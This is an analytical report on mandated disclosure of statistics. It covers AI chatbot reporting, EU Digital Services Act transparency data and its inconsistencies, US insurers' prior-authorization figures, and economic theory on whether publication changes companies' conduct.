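When statisticians change methods, they normally run the old and new ones side by side for a while and publish both results. OpenAI does something similar when it puts GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the same simulation, so that faults in the simulation largely cancel out. But OpenAI said it was infeasible to check the earlier forecasts fairly against what later happened, because the process had changed so much since the GPT-5.5 card. A reporting rule could require a dated log of changes to the model, the filters and the grader, and an overlap period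 whenever the grader changes.

### The privacy cost

Every improvement described so far involves reading more of other people's conversations. Company B's detector flags about 19,500 conversations in every ten million, and roughly half of the flagged users are not in crisis. Measuring its recall by random checks would mean opening millions more conversations that it had passed as harmless. People tell chatbots about their marriages and illnesses, usually without thinking that a person might read it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing material, including one former reader who felt as if she "read people’s diaries for a living".

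Some signs of danger look ordinary on their own and become recognizable only across several conversations. OpenAI has developed "safety summaries" to carry this context forward in cases of self-harm and harm to others. A detector that uses these summaries should find more real cases, but the company has to keep a running note on a user's state of mind.

With automated grading, fewer people read users' conversations. Anthropic's Clio system, as Dai and colleagues describe it, groups Claude conversations into clusters and has Claude label each one, to show the company what people use the chatbot for. But unless people check an automated grader's work, its recall and false-alarm rate are unknown, and OpenAI's 0.15% figure lacked both. Limiting human checks to the conversations of users who consent is probably the best compromise, provided the company publishes the share of users this excludes.

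Dai and colleagues propose another source, in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI system and an administrator looks for patterns. This doesn't require scanning the conversations of users who didn't complain. But the reports don't give a reliable rate, because the administrator can't know how many people had the same experience and didn't report it. American health agencies have the same problem with reports of vaccine side effects, so they compare the number of reports with the number they would expect without the vaccine. This works because doctors know roughly how often conditions such as heart inflammation occur without vaccination, but nobody has yet measured a normal rate for most of what chatbots do wrong.

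## Standardized reports on automated decisions

Online platforms in the European Union and many health insurers in the United States already have to publish figures on decisions that software makes or helps make. Software may delete a post on a platform or help an insurer decide whether to pay for a scan. These decisions can be too strict or too lenient, and the person affected can usually appeal, so the figures resemble those proposed for AI systems.

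### How the Digital Services Act reports work

The EU's Digital Services Act governs how online services deal with illegal content and enforce their own rules. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms of that size must report their moderation decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account, in two places.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms publish totals in a transparency report twice a year. The Commission has also run the Transparency Database, a public collection of individual decisions, since September 2023, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. A platform that restricts a post must give the user a statement of reasons and submit an anonymized version to the database. Outsiders can add up these records and compare the sum with the total in the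 platform's report. None of the AI reporting rules in force allows this check.

Until mid-2025 the platforms chose their own formats and categories. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these with one set of spreadsheets and one list of types of illegal content. Reports cover January to June or July to December, and platforms have two months to publish them. A platform must enter a zero where something could have happened but didn't, and leave the field blank where it could not have happened. A platform that corrects a report must explain the change and keep the old version public for five years. The first reports in the new format came out in February 2026 and the second in August.

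The reports cover, among other things, users' complaints and how many decisions the platform reversed. They also give the number of measures the platform took solely by automated means, and the accuracy, precision and recall of the automated systems. Very large platforms must give these last three figures separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages. A detector that works well in English may miss most threats written in Maltese, and an average for the whole EU would hide this.

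Under the regulation, platforms also report a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that went to illegal or rule-breaking content. This is probably the figure closest to what users experience, but platforms give it in a free-text field, so it is harder to compare than the counts.

### What the accuracy figures mean

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first standardized reports from eight large social media platforms and collected all 630 million records that the platforms had sent to the database for the second half of 2025. The platforms reported the first three columns of figures below. The last column is calculated from those three, as explained below the table.

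| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
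| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

Accuracy is the share of all items, including harmless ones, that the system labeled correctly. When violations are rare, a system can get a high score by labeling everything harmless. YouTube's figures for user content are consistent with a sample in which about 10,800 of every million items break the rules. With a recall of 0.0015, the system would find only 16 of those violations, but its accuracy would be about 98.9%, the same as if YouTube switched it off.

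Facebook's accuracy of 1.00 is similarly uninformative. Its systems missed 48 of every 100 violations, but if fewer than 1% of posts break the rules, those misses are too few to change the rounded figure.

YouTube's reported recall implies that its system misses 1,997 of every 2,000 violations. The company may have measured something unusual, because such a system would hardly be worth running and YouTube reports almost perfect recall for advertisements.

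The last column of the table suggests that the platforms tested their systems on very different material. A system's errors are the violations it missed plus its false alarms. If v is the share of tested items that break the rules, then

1 − accuracy = v × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

Solving for v gives about 1% for YouTube's user content and 96% for TikTok. It is implausible that 96% of all TikTok videos break the rules, so TikTok presumably tested its system mostly on videos it already suspected. Such a test would miss many of the violations that nobody suspected, so TikTok's recall of 0.938 doesn't show that its system is better than Facebook's.

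The formula has no valid solution for Snapchat. Its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 0.90, but Snapchat reported 0.84. The three numbers must describe different sets of items, or averages over several systems. The same could be true of other platforms, in which case their implied shares would also be wrong.

Three years earlier, *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) had warned of both problems. It noted that plain accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, and that the Act didn't specify which items to test or how to decide the right answer for each. The 2024 regulation addressed the first problem by adding precision and recall. For the second, it only requires platforms to describe their methods, so they can still choose their own test items.

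Most platforms did not give a full breakdown by language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. The study contradicts itself about LinkedIn. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. Figures by country are a poor substitute, since a figure for Belgium, for example, mixes Dutch, French and German.

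### Checking the reports against the database

A platform's report and its database records should describe the same decisions. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service, and for actions that followed a notice, in which somebody reports content as illegal. These are some of the results:

| Platform and type of action | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
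|---|---|---|
| Facebook, own initiative | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok, own initiative | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, own initiative (user content) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat, own initiative | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| Snapchat, notices | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| LinkedIn, notices | 24,570 | 484 |
| X, notices | none | 388,095 |

Facebook's figures differ by about 7%, which could come from small differences in timing or definition. Snapchat's notice figures differ by a factor of almost 600, and in the opposite direction from its own-initiative figures.

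Part of the reason may be confusion over what counts as a notice. *Counting without accountability* (2025), Jella Ohnesorge's analysis of older reports for HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, found that platforms mixed up formal notices of illegal content with ordinary complaints about rule-breaking. Snapchat may have filed ordinary complaints as notices in the database but not in its report. That would not explain everything, because Snapchat sent the database only 2.45 million records of all kinds but reported 19.79 million own-initiative actions.

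The second source is worth having because a platform can appear highly compliant in its transparency report while its database records are poor, as X did. Trujillo and colleagues scored each platform's reporting from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). X's transparency report scored 4.67, tied with Facebook and Instagram for the highest of the eight platforms, but its database records scored 1.00. In almost all of its 218,000 or so records, X described the content as synthetic media, and in practically all of them it reported that it acted on the day the content appeared, without any automation. The researchers consider this implausible and suggest that separate teams handle the two duties.

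Some platforms also submit records to the database more slowly than its purpose requires. They must send them "without undue delay", but X's median delay was 30.9 days and TikTok's was 17.6 days. Snapchat and LinkedIn usually sent theirs the same day.

Even the number of users, the obvious denominator for many rates, is doubtful. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Its parent company, Google, blamed the limits of tracking people across devices without invading their privacy, although the figures cover only signed-in users. Dividing violations by this figure would greatly understate the rate per Dutch user.

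Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked no database record as fully automated, even though both sources have fields for automated decisions. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn also reported far more automation in one source than in the other. The study attributes much of the mismatch to different readings of terms such as "solely" and "partially" automated. A rule on chatbot escalations would also need to define clearly whether a decision counts as the AI system's when an employee approves its recommendation with one click.

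Some of these faults are old. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) audited the database around a major election, and Trujillo and colleagues cite it as evidence that vague categories and missing details persisted a year after the database launched. The standardized template has made such faults easier to find. Trujillo and colleagues recommend checking every report automatically against the required format. Such a check before publication would have stopped YouTube from entering a PDF link where its user numbers belonged, but it would not have exposed the problems in X's records, which were in the right format.

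### The Commission, the critics and the auditors

The European Commission welcomed the first standardized reports in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), saying that people could now easily compare how often platforms acted on problems such as scams or cyber violence. It also said that matching categories would allow large-scale checks between the reports and the database, and such checks soon found the discrepancies above. The claim about easy comparison looks premature when a platform's two totals can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

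By December the European Commission was more cautious. Its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* describes a meeting with platforms and national regulators on December 2, 2026, about data quality and inconsistencies between the two sources. It says the data must be "complete, accurate and comparable", and that participants committed to cooperating.

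Other critics see a more fundamental problem than data quality. Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025), by Stefania di Stefano and Suzanne Vergnolle, reports on a workshop of 30 experts and calls the reporting a "ritualistic process that prioritises form over substance". They wrote before the standardized reports appeared, so some of their complaints, such as inconsistent formats and periods, are now partly out of date. But they also warned that a rigid template could encourage "cosmetic compliance", which describes X's neat report and useless database records fairly well.

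Ohnesorge mainly objects that the reports don't show why platforms decide as they do. In the first half of 2024, for example, Snapchat received 82,011 notices about false information. It deleted 106 pieces of content, warned 255 accounts and locked 12. These figures don't show whether nearly all of the notices were unfounded or Snapchat ignored many good ones. Platforms also usually check content against their own rules first, and if they delete it for breaking them, they never decide whether it was illegal. A platform may therefore report few illegal posts because its own rules are broad.

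Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate, proportionate or effective.

The Act also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm, which can reject a platform's reasoning as well as count its decisions. Very large services must publish the audit report, their own assessment of the risks they create, and their planned response to the auditor. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people toward less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

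No template would have produced that judgment. But Pornhub had received the same rating the year before and still refused, so the published rating alone evidently didn't persuade it. The documents measure companies against the risks that the Act lists and, as Scott and Jahangir also note, don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. Some numbers in the risk assessments have familiar gaps. For example, TikTok said it had labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether that was all the AI-generated video on the platform or only what TikTok had found.

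### ChatGPT joins the reporting system

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine because it can search the web and has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU (EUbusiness, *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox will have to comply with stricter EU Internet standards*, 2026). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* reports that it is the first generative AI service in this tier and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's general timetable, the first transparency report with the additional information should follow within six months of designation, by the end of February 2027.

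That report will probably contain few statistics on what ChatGPT does. The template has rows for government orders, users' notices and the provider's own moderation, but none for wrong answers or refusals. The breakdown of accuracy by language applies only to platforms, not search engines. The yearly risk assessment may be more informative, since OpenAI will have to consider effects on minors and on users' mental well-being, though OpenAI will write it itself, mostly in prose.

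### What American health insurers must post

Many American insurers require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before providing certain treatments. Insurers use it to avoid paying for unnecessary care, but it can delay or block care that patients need. A 2024 federal rule, CMS-0057-F, requires insurers in several public programs to post yearly figures on these decisions on their own websites. It covers Medicare Advantage (private plans within Medicare, the program mainly for older people), Medicaid (for people on low incomes) and plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace, HealthCare.gov.

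Insurers must post the percentages of requests they approved and denied, the percentage approved after an appeal, and the average and median time to a decision. They report most of these figures separately for urgent requests. The figures exclude prescription drugs. The first figures, for 2025, were due by March 31, 2026.

KFF, a health policy research organization, had trouble even finding them. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* (2026), published two days after the deadline, noted that insurers put the figures in different places and that some spread them over several pages. By August KFF had collected figures for 14 large insurers covering about 71 million people. These are the results from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) for standard, non-urgent requests:

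| Market | Denied | Range among large insurers | Denials reversed, of those appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 5% (Elevance) to 17% (UnitedHealth) | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 2% (L.A. Care) to 23% (Independence) | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 3% (GuideWell) to 25% (Centene) | 43% |

The reversal rates don't show that two-thirds of all Medicare Advantage denials were wrong, because patients rarely appeal and those who do may have stronger cases. Insurers also deny some requests because a doctor left out a document, then reverse the denial when it arrives. In Medicare Advantage, an independent reviewer automatically examines every denial that the insurer upholds on appeal. Federal inspectors have suggested that this may encourage insurers to review appeals more carefully, which could explain the higher reversal rate.

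The denial rates are hard to compare across insurers, partly because insurers differ in case mix and partly because they decide which treatments need approval. Suppose one insurer requires approval for many routine treatments, gets 200 requests per 100 members and denies 5%. Another requires it only for a few doubtful treatments, gets 50 requests per 100 members and denies 20%. Each denies ten requests per 100 members, but the first insurer's denial rate is a quarter of the second's. The first insurer also puts doctors through four times as much paperwork. KFF had earlier found this pattern in Medicare Advantage, where insurers with more requests per member denied a smaller share of them.

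Some insurers exempt doctors from review if they nearly always approve those doctors' requests. This is good for the doctors and their patients, but it removes easy approvals from the figures and so raises the insurer's denial rate. An insurer that cared mainly about the published rate would end the exemptions.

Many of these problems would be smaller if insurers had to post the number of requests, which the rule leaves optional. For example, KFF reported in April that UnitedHealth had posted an approval rate of 95% in Medicare Advantage, but in August it put the company's denial rate for standard requests at 17%. KFF doesn't explain the difference. It may have weighted each contract by its number of members. Suppose an insurer has two contracts with the same number of members, one with 90,000 requests and 5% denied, and the other with 10,000 requests and 29% denied. The average denial rate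 weighted by members is 17%, but only 7.4% of all requests were denied.

A posted reversal rate of 0% is also ambiguous without counts, because it may mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. The median time for standard requests was about one day in all three markets, far below the limit of 14 or 15 days, but a median doesn't show how long the slower half took.

Readers can't separate automated decisions from human ones in the posted figures because the rule doesn't ask insurers to say whether software made or recommended a decision. KFF thinks the short response times probably reflect greater use of AI and electronic systems, but the figures can't confirm it. The Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, a bill in Congress, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. The experience with Facebook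 and Instagram suggests that those counts would depend heavily on how regulators define an automated decision.

CMS, the federal agency behind the rule, has started to fix it. In July 2026 it said that figures don't count as public if visitors can't find them by navigating the website normally. A proposed rule would require counts, standardize the denominators and add prescription drugs. It would still not require figures for each type of treatment, so a patient who needs a knee replacement could not find out how often an insurer refuses one.

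### Whether conduct has changed

Nobody has yet shown that either regime changed the conduct it measures. For the Digital Services Act, Trujillo and colleagues tested whether platforms reported consistently, not whether they moderated better. Only two rounds of standardized reports exist, and the reports before them used categories too different to serve as a baseline. The template also took effect for every platform on the same day, so researchers can't compare early and late adopters in a natural experiment.

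A large change in the figures may not reflect a change in moderation. Pinterest sent the database about two records per user for the second half of 2025, compared with about 0.5 in the study of its first records. It may have moderated much more, recorded the same work differently, or counted over a longer period. Trujillo and colleagues call the rise odd and can't explain it. When a platform does improve, the Commission's fines may be a bigger cause than the reports. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, for example, in a case related to the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

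It is too early to tell whether public reporting has changed insurers' conduct, because the first posted figures describe decisions made in 2025, before any customer could see the figures. Medicare Advantage insurers had already been reporting denials to the government for years, and KFF found that their 2025 denial rates were similar to those in its previous analysis. This is weak evidence that the earlier reporting did little, although the mix of requests may have changed.

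If the 2026 figures show faster responses, publication will be only one of several possible causes. Since January, Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans have had only seven days to decide standard requests, and in 2025 a group of insurers promised to approve more requests in real time by 2027. Marketplace plans kept their old 15-day limit, so researchers may be able to separate the effect of the new deadline from the other causes.

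The best sign so far that such figures can matter comes from Massachusetts, which made insurers submit much more detailed data in 2025, with counts for each type of treatment. The state identified treatments with many requests and high approval rates, where prior authorization seemed to achieve little besides delay. It then banned prior authorization for a wide range of treatments within insurers' networks, including physical therapy and radiology for cancer patients. Insurers there have to change their conduct because a regulator used the figures to write a rule. The regulator could do this because it had the breakdown by treatment that the federal postings lack.

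## Why publication might change conduct, and why it might not

A company with good figures has good reason to publish them, so it isn't obvious why a law is needed. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, argued that companies with bad figures would end up publishing too, which economists call unraveling.

Suppose that many companies sell chatbots and that their quality scores range evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it for free, and customers pay in proportion to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes, customers expect the average, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining companies score between 0 and 50, so customers expect 25 from them, and every company between 25 and 50 publishes as well. The expected score of the rest keeps halving, to 12.5 and then 6.25, until only a company at the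 very bottom has nothing to gain by publishing. Customers therefore assume that a silent company has the lowest score, and a mandate would achieve nothing because the other companies have already published.

### Why companies stay silent

The result depends on strong assumptions. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight, including that quality has a single dimension, that publishing costs nothing, and that customers draw the right conclusion from silence. Relaxing just one can leave a large group of silent companies. In the example above, the results would be:

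| Change to the example | Who stays silent |
|---|---|
| Publishing costs as much as 10 points of quality are worth | Companies below 20 |
| Half of customers assume that a silent company is average | Companies below 33 |
| Half of companies have never measured their quality | Those companies, and any others below 41 |

In the first row, a company at exactly 20 does equally well whether or not it publishes. It gets 10 if it publishes, which is 20 minus the cost of 10, and customers also expect 10 if it doesn't, because that is the average of the companies that don't publish. The second row assumes the price is halfway between what the two groups of customers would pay.

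The last row probably fits AI companies best. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that measured its error rate and disliked the result from one that never measured it. A duty to publish could make this worse by discouraging companies from measuring. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings. A rule for chatbots would therefore have to require companies to measure as well as publish.

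Markets outside AI offer plenty of evidence that unraveling fails, meaning that competition doesn't push every company to disclose voluntarily. Before the United States required nutrition labels, many makers of high-fat salad dressing left the fat content off the bottle, and the fattiest dressings lost sales once labels became mandatory. Only about half of American health maintenance organizations, a type of health insurer, voluntarily published their quality scores. Some had already been measured but asked to keep the results private, so the cost of measurement wasn't the main obstacle.

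Customers often don't treat a company's silence as bad news. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) cites research on films that studios released without showing them to critics first, usually because they expected bad reviews. These films initially did better than films that critics had seen and panned.

Even a company with relatively good figures may prefer not to publish them if doing so would remind customers of a danger that its product shares with all its rivals' products. A maker of less harmful cigarettes has little to gain from a public discussion of how harmful cigarettes are. The same may be true of a chatbot company with an unusually low rate of conversations about suicide.

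These failures support a mandate in some markets, but not all. If companies don't publish statistics only because of the cost, customers already know roughly what to infer from that, and a mandate makes companies spend more on publishing than the information is worth.

### From a published figure to better conduct

A mandate can make companies publish, but it can't make anybody use the result. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 18 disclosure policies and described how a successful one works as a cycle. Users notice the information, understand it and change what they do. The company notices the change, works out the reason for it and responds in the way legislators wanted. The cycle can break at any step:

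| Step | How it can break |
|---|---|
| Users get the information in time | American employers must announce large plant closings 60 days ahead, usually too late for workers to change the decision |
| Users understand it | In one study, workers grasped only about 60% of the information on safety sheets for hazardous chemicals |
| Users can act on it | Many of those workers can't easily change jobs or persuade managers to use other chemicals |
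| The company understands the reaction | A cereal maker may blame a rival's advertising for lost sales when shoppers are avoiding sugar |
| The company can respond | Car makers need three or four years to redesign a model that rolls over too easily |
| The response serves the policy's purpose | Enron and other companies hid expenses to make their published earnings look better |

The book examines eight of the policies in detail. Only two, company accounts and restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles, had become a routine part of decisions for both the organizations disclosing the information and the people using it.

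People other than customers can also use published data. American banks must disclose the race, sex, income and neighborhood of the people they lend to. Few people look at these data before applying for a mortgage, but community groups used them to show discrimination. Banks were most attentive when they wanted to merge, because regulators could then hold a poor lending record against them. Similarly, Massachusetts used insurers' figures to restrict prior authorization.

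Users may also want something different from what legislators want. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005), in *From Food to Finance*, point out that nutrition labels were meant to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers used them to lose weight, cutting calories while often still eating saturated fat. Similarly, many users want a chatbot that does what they ask. If they used published refusal rates to choose the one with the fewest refusals, more cautious companies would lose users.

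### Customers who switch and companies that improve

When the cycle works, results can improve because customers move to better companies or because companies get better. Suppose two companies each have half the market, with error rates of 2% and 4%, so that 3% of all answers are wrong. If a tenth of the worse company's customers switch to the better one, the overall rate falls to 2.9%, although neither company changed its conduct. If nobody switches but the worse company cuts its error rate to 3%, the overall rate falls to 2.5%.

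Published information often leads few people to switch. Dranove and Jin describe a study of retired federal employees in the United States in which publishing health plan ratings led only 0.7% of them to change plans. The ratings were worth an estimated $160 a year to each person whose choice they changed, but only $1.11 averaged over everyone in the study.

Companies may improve anyway, because managers often act before customers do. They may fear bad publicity, a new regulation or a rival's advertisement, and some would be embarrassed to come last. One study of drinking water in Massachusetts suggests that such motives can matter a great deal. Larger utilities had to mail reports on contaminants directly to their customers, and the study found that this reduced their violations of water standards by 30% to 44%. Customers switching can hardly explain the fall, since households can rarely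 choose another water company, though fewer recorded violations don't necessarily mean cleaner water.

### Better on the measured task, worse on the others

In 1991 Milgrom and another economist, Bengt Holmström, published a model of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays for results on the measured tasks, the employee takes time from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The model implies that a flat wage can be better than a bonus for the measured tasks alone, if the employee would do some work on every task without a bonus.

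Publication can act like such a bonus. Imagine a chatbot company with 100 staff hours a month for improving its answers. It can spend them on factual errors, which it must publish, or on the chatbot's habit of flattering users, which nobody counts. Suppose that *h* hours on either problem prevent 10√*h* harmful answers, so that the first few hours achieve the most:

| | Hours on errors | Hours on flattery | Harmful answers prevented |
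|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 50 | 50 | 71 + 71 = 142 |
| After, with the same budget | 80 | 20 | 89 + 45 = 134 |
| After, with a bigger budget | 96 | 24 | 98 + 49 = 147 |

The effect on users depends largely on whether publication increases the company's total effort or only reallocates it. If the budget stays the same, the published error figure improves but users end up worse off. If publication also leads the company to spend more, users can gain even though most of the time still goes to errors. With this 80:20 split, the budget would have to rise by about 11% to leave users no worse off than before.

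American nursing homes seem to have shifted effort toward the quality measures that were published instead of increasing it overall. The government collected many measures but published only some. According to a study that Dranove and Jin summarize, the published measures then improved by an insignificant amount and the unpublished ones got worse, with no sign that the homes spent more on quality. Another study was more encouraging, finding that the worse homes improved relative to the better ones, especially where there was more competition.

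Publishing more measures helps if improving one tends to worsen another, as with the share of harmful requests a chatbot answers and the share of harmless ones it refuses. But a regulator is unlikely to think of everything that matters about a chatbot, and some of what matters, such as whether users become too dependent, is hard to count.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, performance on the measured task improves. The British economist Charles Goodhart warned in the 1970s that even this may not happen. He was writing about central banks, which had found stable statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy. He argued that such relationships tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control.

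Suppose chatbots with fewer complaints are better. A researcher could use the number of complaints as a rough guide to quality as long as companies had no reason to care about it. Once a regulator ranks companies by that number, a company may move its complaint form three menus deep. It would then receive fewer complaints without improving its chatbot, and the researcher could no longer use the number to judge quality.

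In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that when officials rely heavily on a social statistic to make decisions, people have more reason to corrupt it, and the activity it monitors also suffers. A company that wanted to report fewer escalations could make its chatbot slower to offer a crisis line, which would damage both the statistic and the service.

People often call these warnings laws, but neither includes an estimate of how much distortion to expect or how soon. A figure that companies partly game may still be more informative than no figure, so the warnings are a reason to check published figures closely rather than to publish none.

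### The case against mandated disclosure

In the article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that disclosure laws mostly fail because they require too much of everyone involved. Legislators have to work out what people need to know, companies have to explain it clearly, and readers need the time, skill and interest to use it. Legislators like these laws because they look cheap and hardly anybody objects to them, so the notices pile up and each gets less attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also warned that a disclosure law can take the place of a more effective rule.

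Loewenstein and colleagues report that one article spends 12 pages listing disclosure requirements. One requirement is that funeral sellers in California tell customers there is no evidence that a sealed casket preserves a body. Other research supports the complaint that people pay little attention to disclosures. In one study, fewer than 3% of consumers read websites' privacy disclosures. Another estimated that if all American consumers read them, the time spent would be worth $652 billion a year.

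This argument is most convincing for notices that ordinary people are supposed to read before each decision. A quarterly table of chatbot error rates could do some good even if far fewer people read it. A hospital's purchasing manager might use it to choose a system for thousands of patients, and a journalist might embarrass the company with the highest error rate by reporting it.

Loewenstein and two colleagues accept that consumers ignore most disclosures, but argue that disclosure can still change how the disclosing company behaves. They call this the "telltale heart effect", after Edgar Allan Poe's story about a murderer who confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. They aren't neutral, since all three favor disclosure in general and one of them, Sunstein, promoted it as head of the White House office that reviews regulations. But some of their examples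 support the effect and others count against it.

When the European Union introduced energy labels for appliances, manufacturers improved their products so much that regulators had to add A+ and A++ grades above the original A. The evidence that buyers responded to the labels is weaker. Calorie counts on menus are a less impressive example. Researchers compared five fast-food chains with outlets in places that had a labeling law to four chains without. The chains facing the law added more healthy main dishes, but the average calories in their main dishes changed no differently than at the other chains.

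Oddly, companies respond to published figures that their customers ignore. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that managers feel guilty or overestimate how many people are watching, and they wonder whether the effect will last once managers learn how little customers care. It might last longer at the big AI companies, since reporters and politicians are watching them.

Disclosure can also make people behave worse. In one survey experiment, people thought it less unethical to give inflated advice when the recipient knew the adviser would earn a bonus for it. In related laboratory experiments, disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest left the people who took the advice worse off. This research is about conflicts of interest, not error rates, but a company that has published a 3% error rate might similarly feel that it has warned its users.

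### AI companies and their users

AI disclosure laws already show some of these weaknesses. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines disclosure rules for training data, the material a model learns from. It describes three fallacies: that the required information will serve the law's purpose, that companies will report it accurately, and that accurate information will change what companies do.

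California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data. The summary doesn't give a novelist a way to search the data to find out whether a model learned from her book. The law also doesn't name an agency to enforce it, and penalties would probably be at most $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues note that enforcement has also been weak for American food labels, which are often a model for AI disclosure. In 1994, random checks by the federal food regulator found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The regulator later stopped doing random checks.

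Even accurate summaries might change little, because developers of large models usually train them on as much of the internet as they can, which leaves a customer who objects with few alternatives.

Public statistics on AI behavior would share the first two problems. California's count of crisis referrals, for instance, doesn't measure how well a chatbot handles a crisis, and outsiders can't check the count because the conversations are private. Lack of choice may be less of a problem, because chatbots from different companies can behave differently even if they learned from similar material. But those differences only help people who can choose which chatbot they use. An employee usually has to use the assistant that the employer bought, and a loan applicant may not know which system a bank uses.

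Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to sweeping mandates. In *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he says they would burden developers and deployers, and that such rules can sometimes "ultimately not produce information that's all that useful". He would prefer reports on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities.

The American health insurers' figures partly support him, since they were hard to find and even harder to compare. But his alternative, a list of critical incidents, can miss serious events if the definition is too narrow, as California's definition missed the Hugging Face breach. A short list of well-defined figures might meet his objection better.

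### What to look for in older disclosure rules

The theory suggests that publication is most likely to improve conduct under these conditions:

- **Somebody who matters to the company uses the figure.** This could be a customer who can leave, an investor, or a regulator with the power to write a stricter rule. It is not enough that the figure is on a website.
- **The company knows how to improve, and improving is easier than gaming.** If nobody knows how to make a chatbot less prone to a certain error, publishing the error rate mostly encourages companies to change how they count.
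- **The figure covers enough of what matters.** Otherwise companies can pay for the improvement by neglecting something else. Researchers can look for this only if they have data on the unpublished part.
- **Outsiders can check the figure, and a false one costs more than a bad one.** Fung and colleagues note that nobody systematically audited American factories' reports of toxic pollution, so nobody knew how accurate they were.
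- **Uneven results are acceptable.** Publication leaves some companies worse than others, and some customers will stay with the worst. Congress could have required labels on leaded gasoline and let drivers choose, but lead damages children's brains, so it banned leaded gasoline instead. Legislators may reach the same view about a chatbot that encourages children to harm themselves.

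## Stock-execution reports and professional readers

Stockbrokers are about as well placed as anyone to use public statistics. They understand the market, have a legal duty to seek good prices for their customers, and can usually send the next order to a different trading venue. Since 2001, American venues have had to publish monthly figures on the prices and speed at which they execute customers' orders. If publication doesn't change the venues' conduct, it probably won't change conduct where readers have less skill and choice.

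### What the reports measure

An investor who buys shares through an app normally lets the broker decide where to send the order. The broker may send it to a stock exchange or to a wholesaler, a trading firm that fills small investors' orders itself. The investor sees the price she paid, but not the price another venue would have given her at the same moment.

Ernst, Malenko and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Best Execution Look Like?*, give an example of how to judge the price. The highest price that anyone is publicly offering to pay for a share is $10.00 and the lowest that anyone is asking is $10.10, so the midpoint is $10.05. An investor buys at $10.07. The American reports measure her cost by the effective spread, which for a purchase is

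effective spread = 2 × (price paid − midpoint)

This comes to 4 cents a share. Doubling the difference makes it comparable with the full gap between the two public prices. That gap is 10 cents here, so she paid 40% of the quoted spread. On 100 shares she paid $2 more than the midpoint, compared with $5 more if she had bought at the public price of $10.10.

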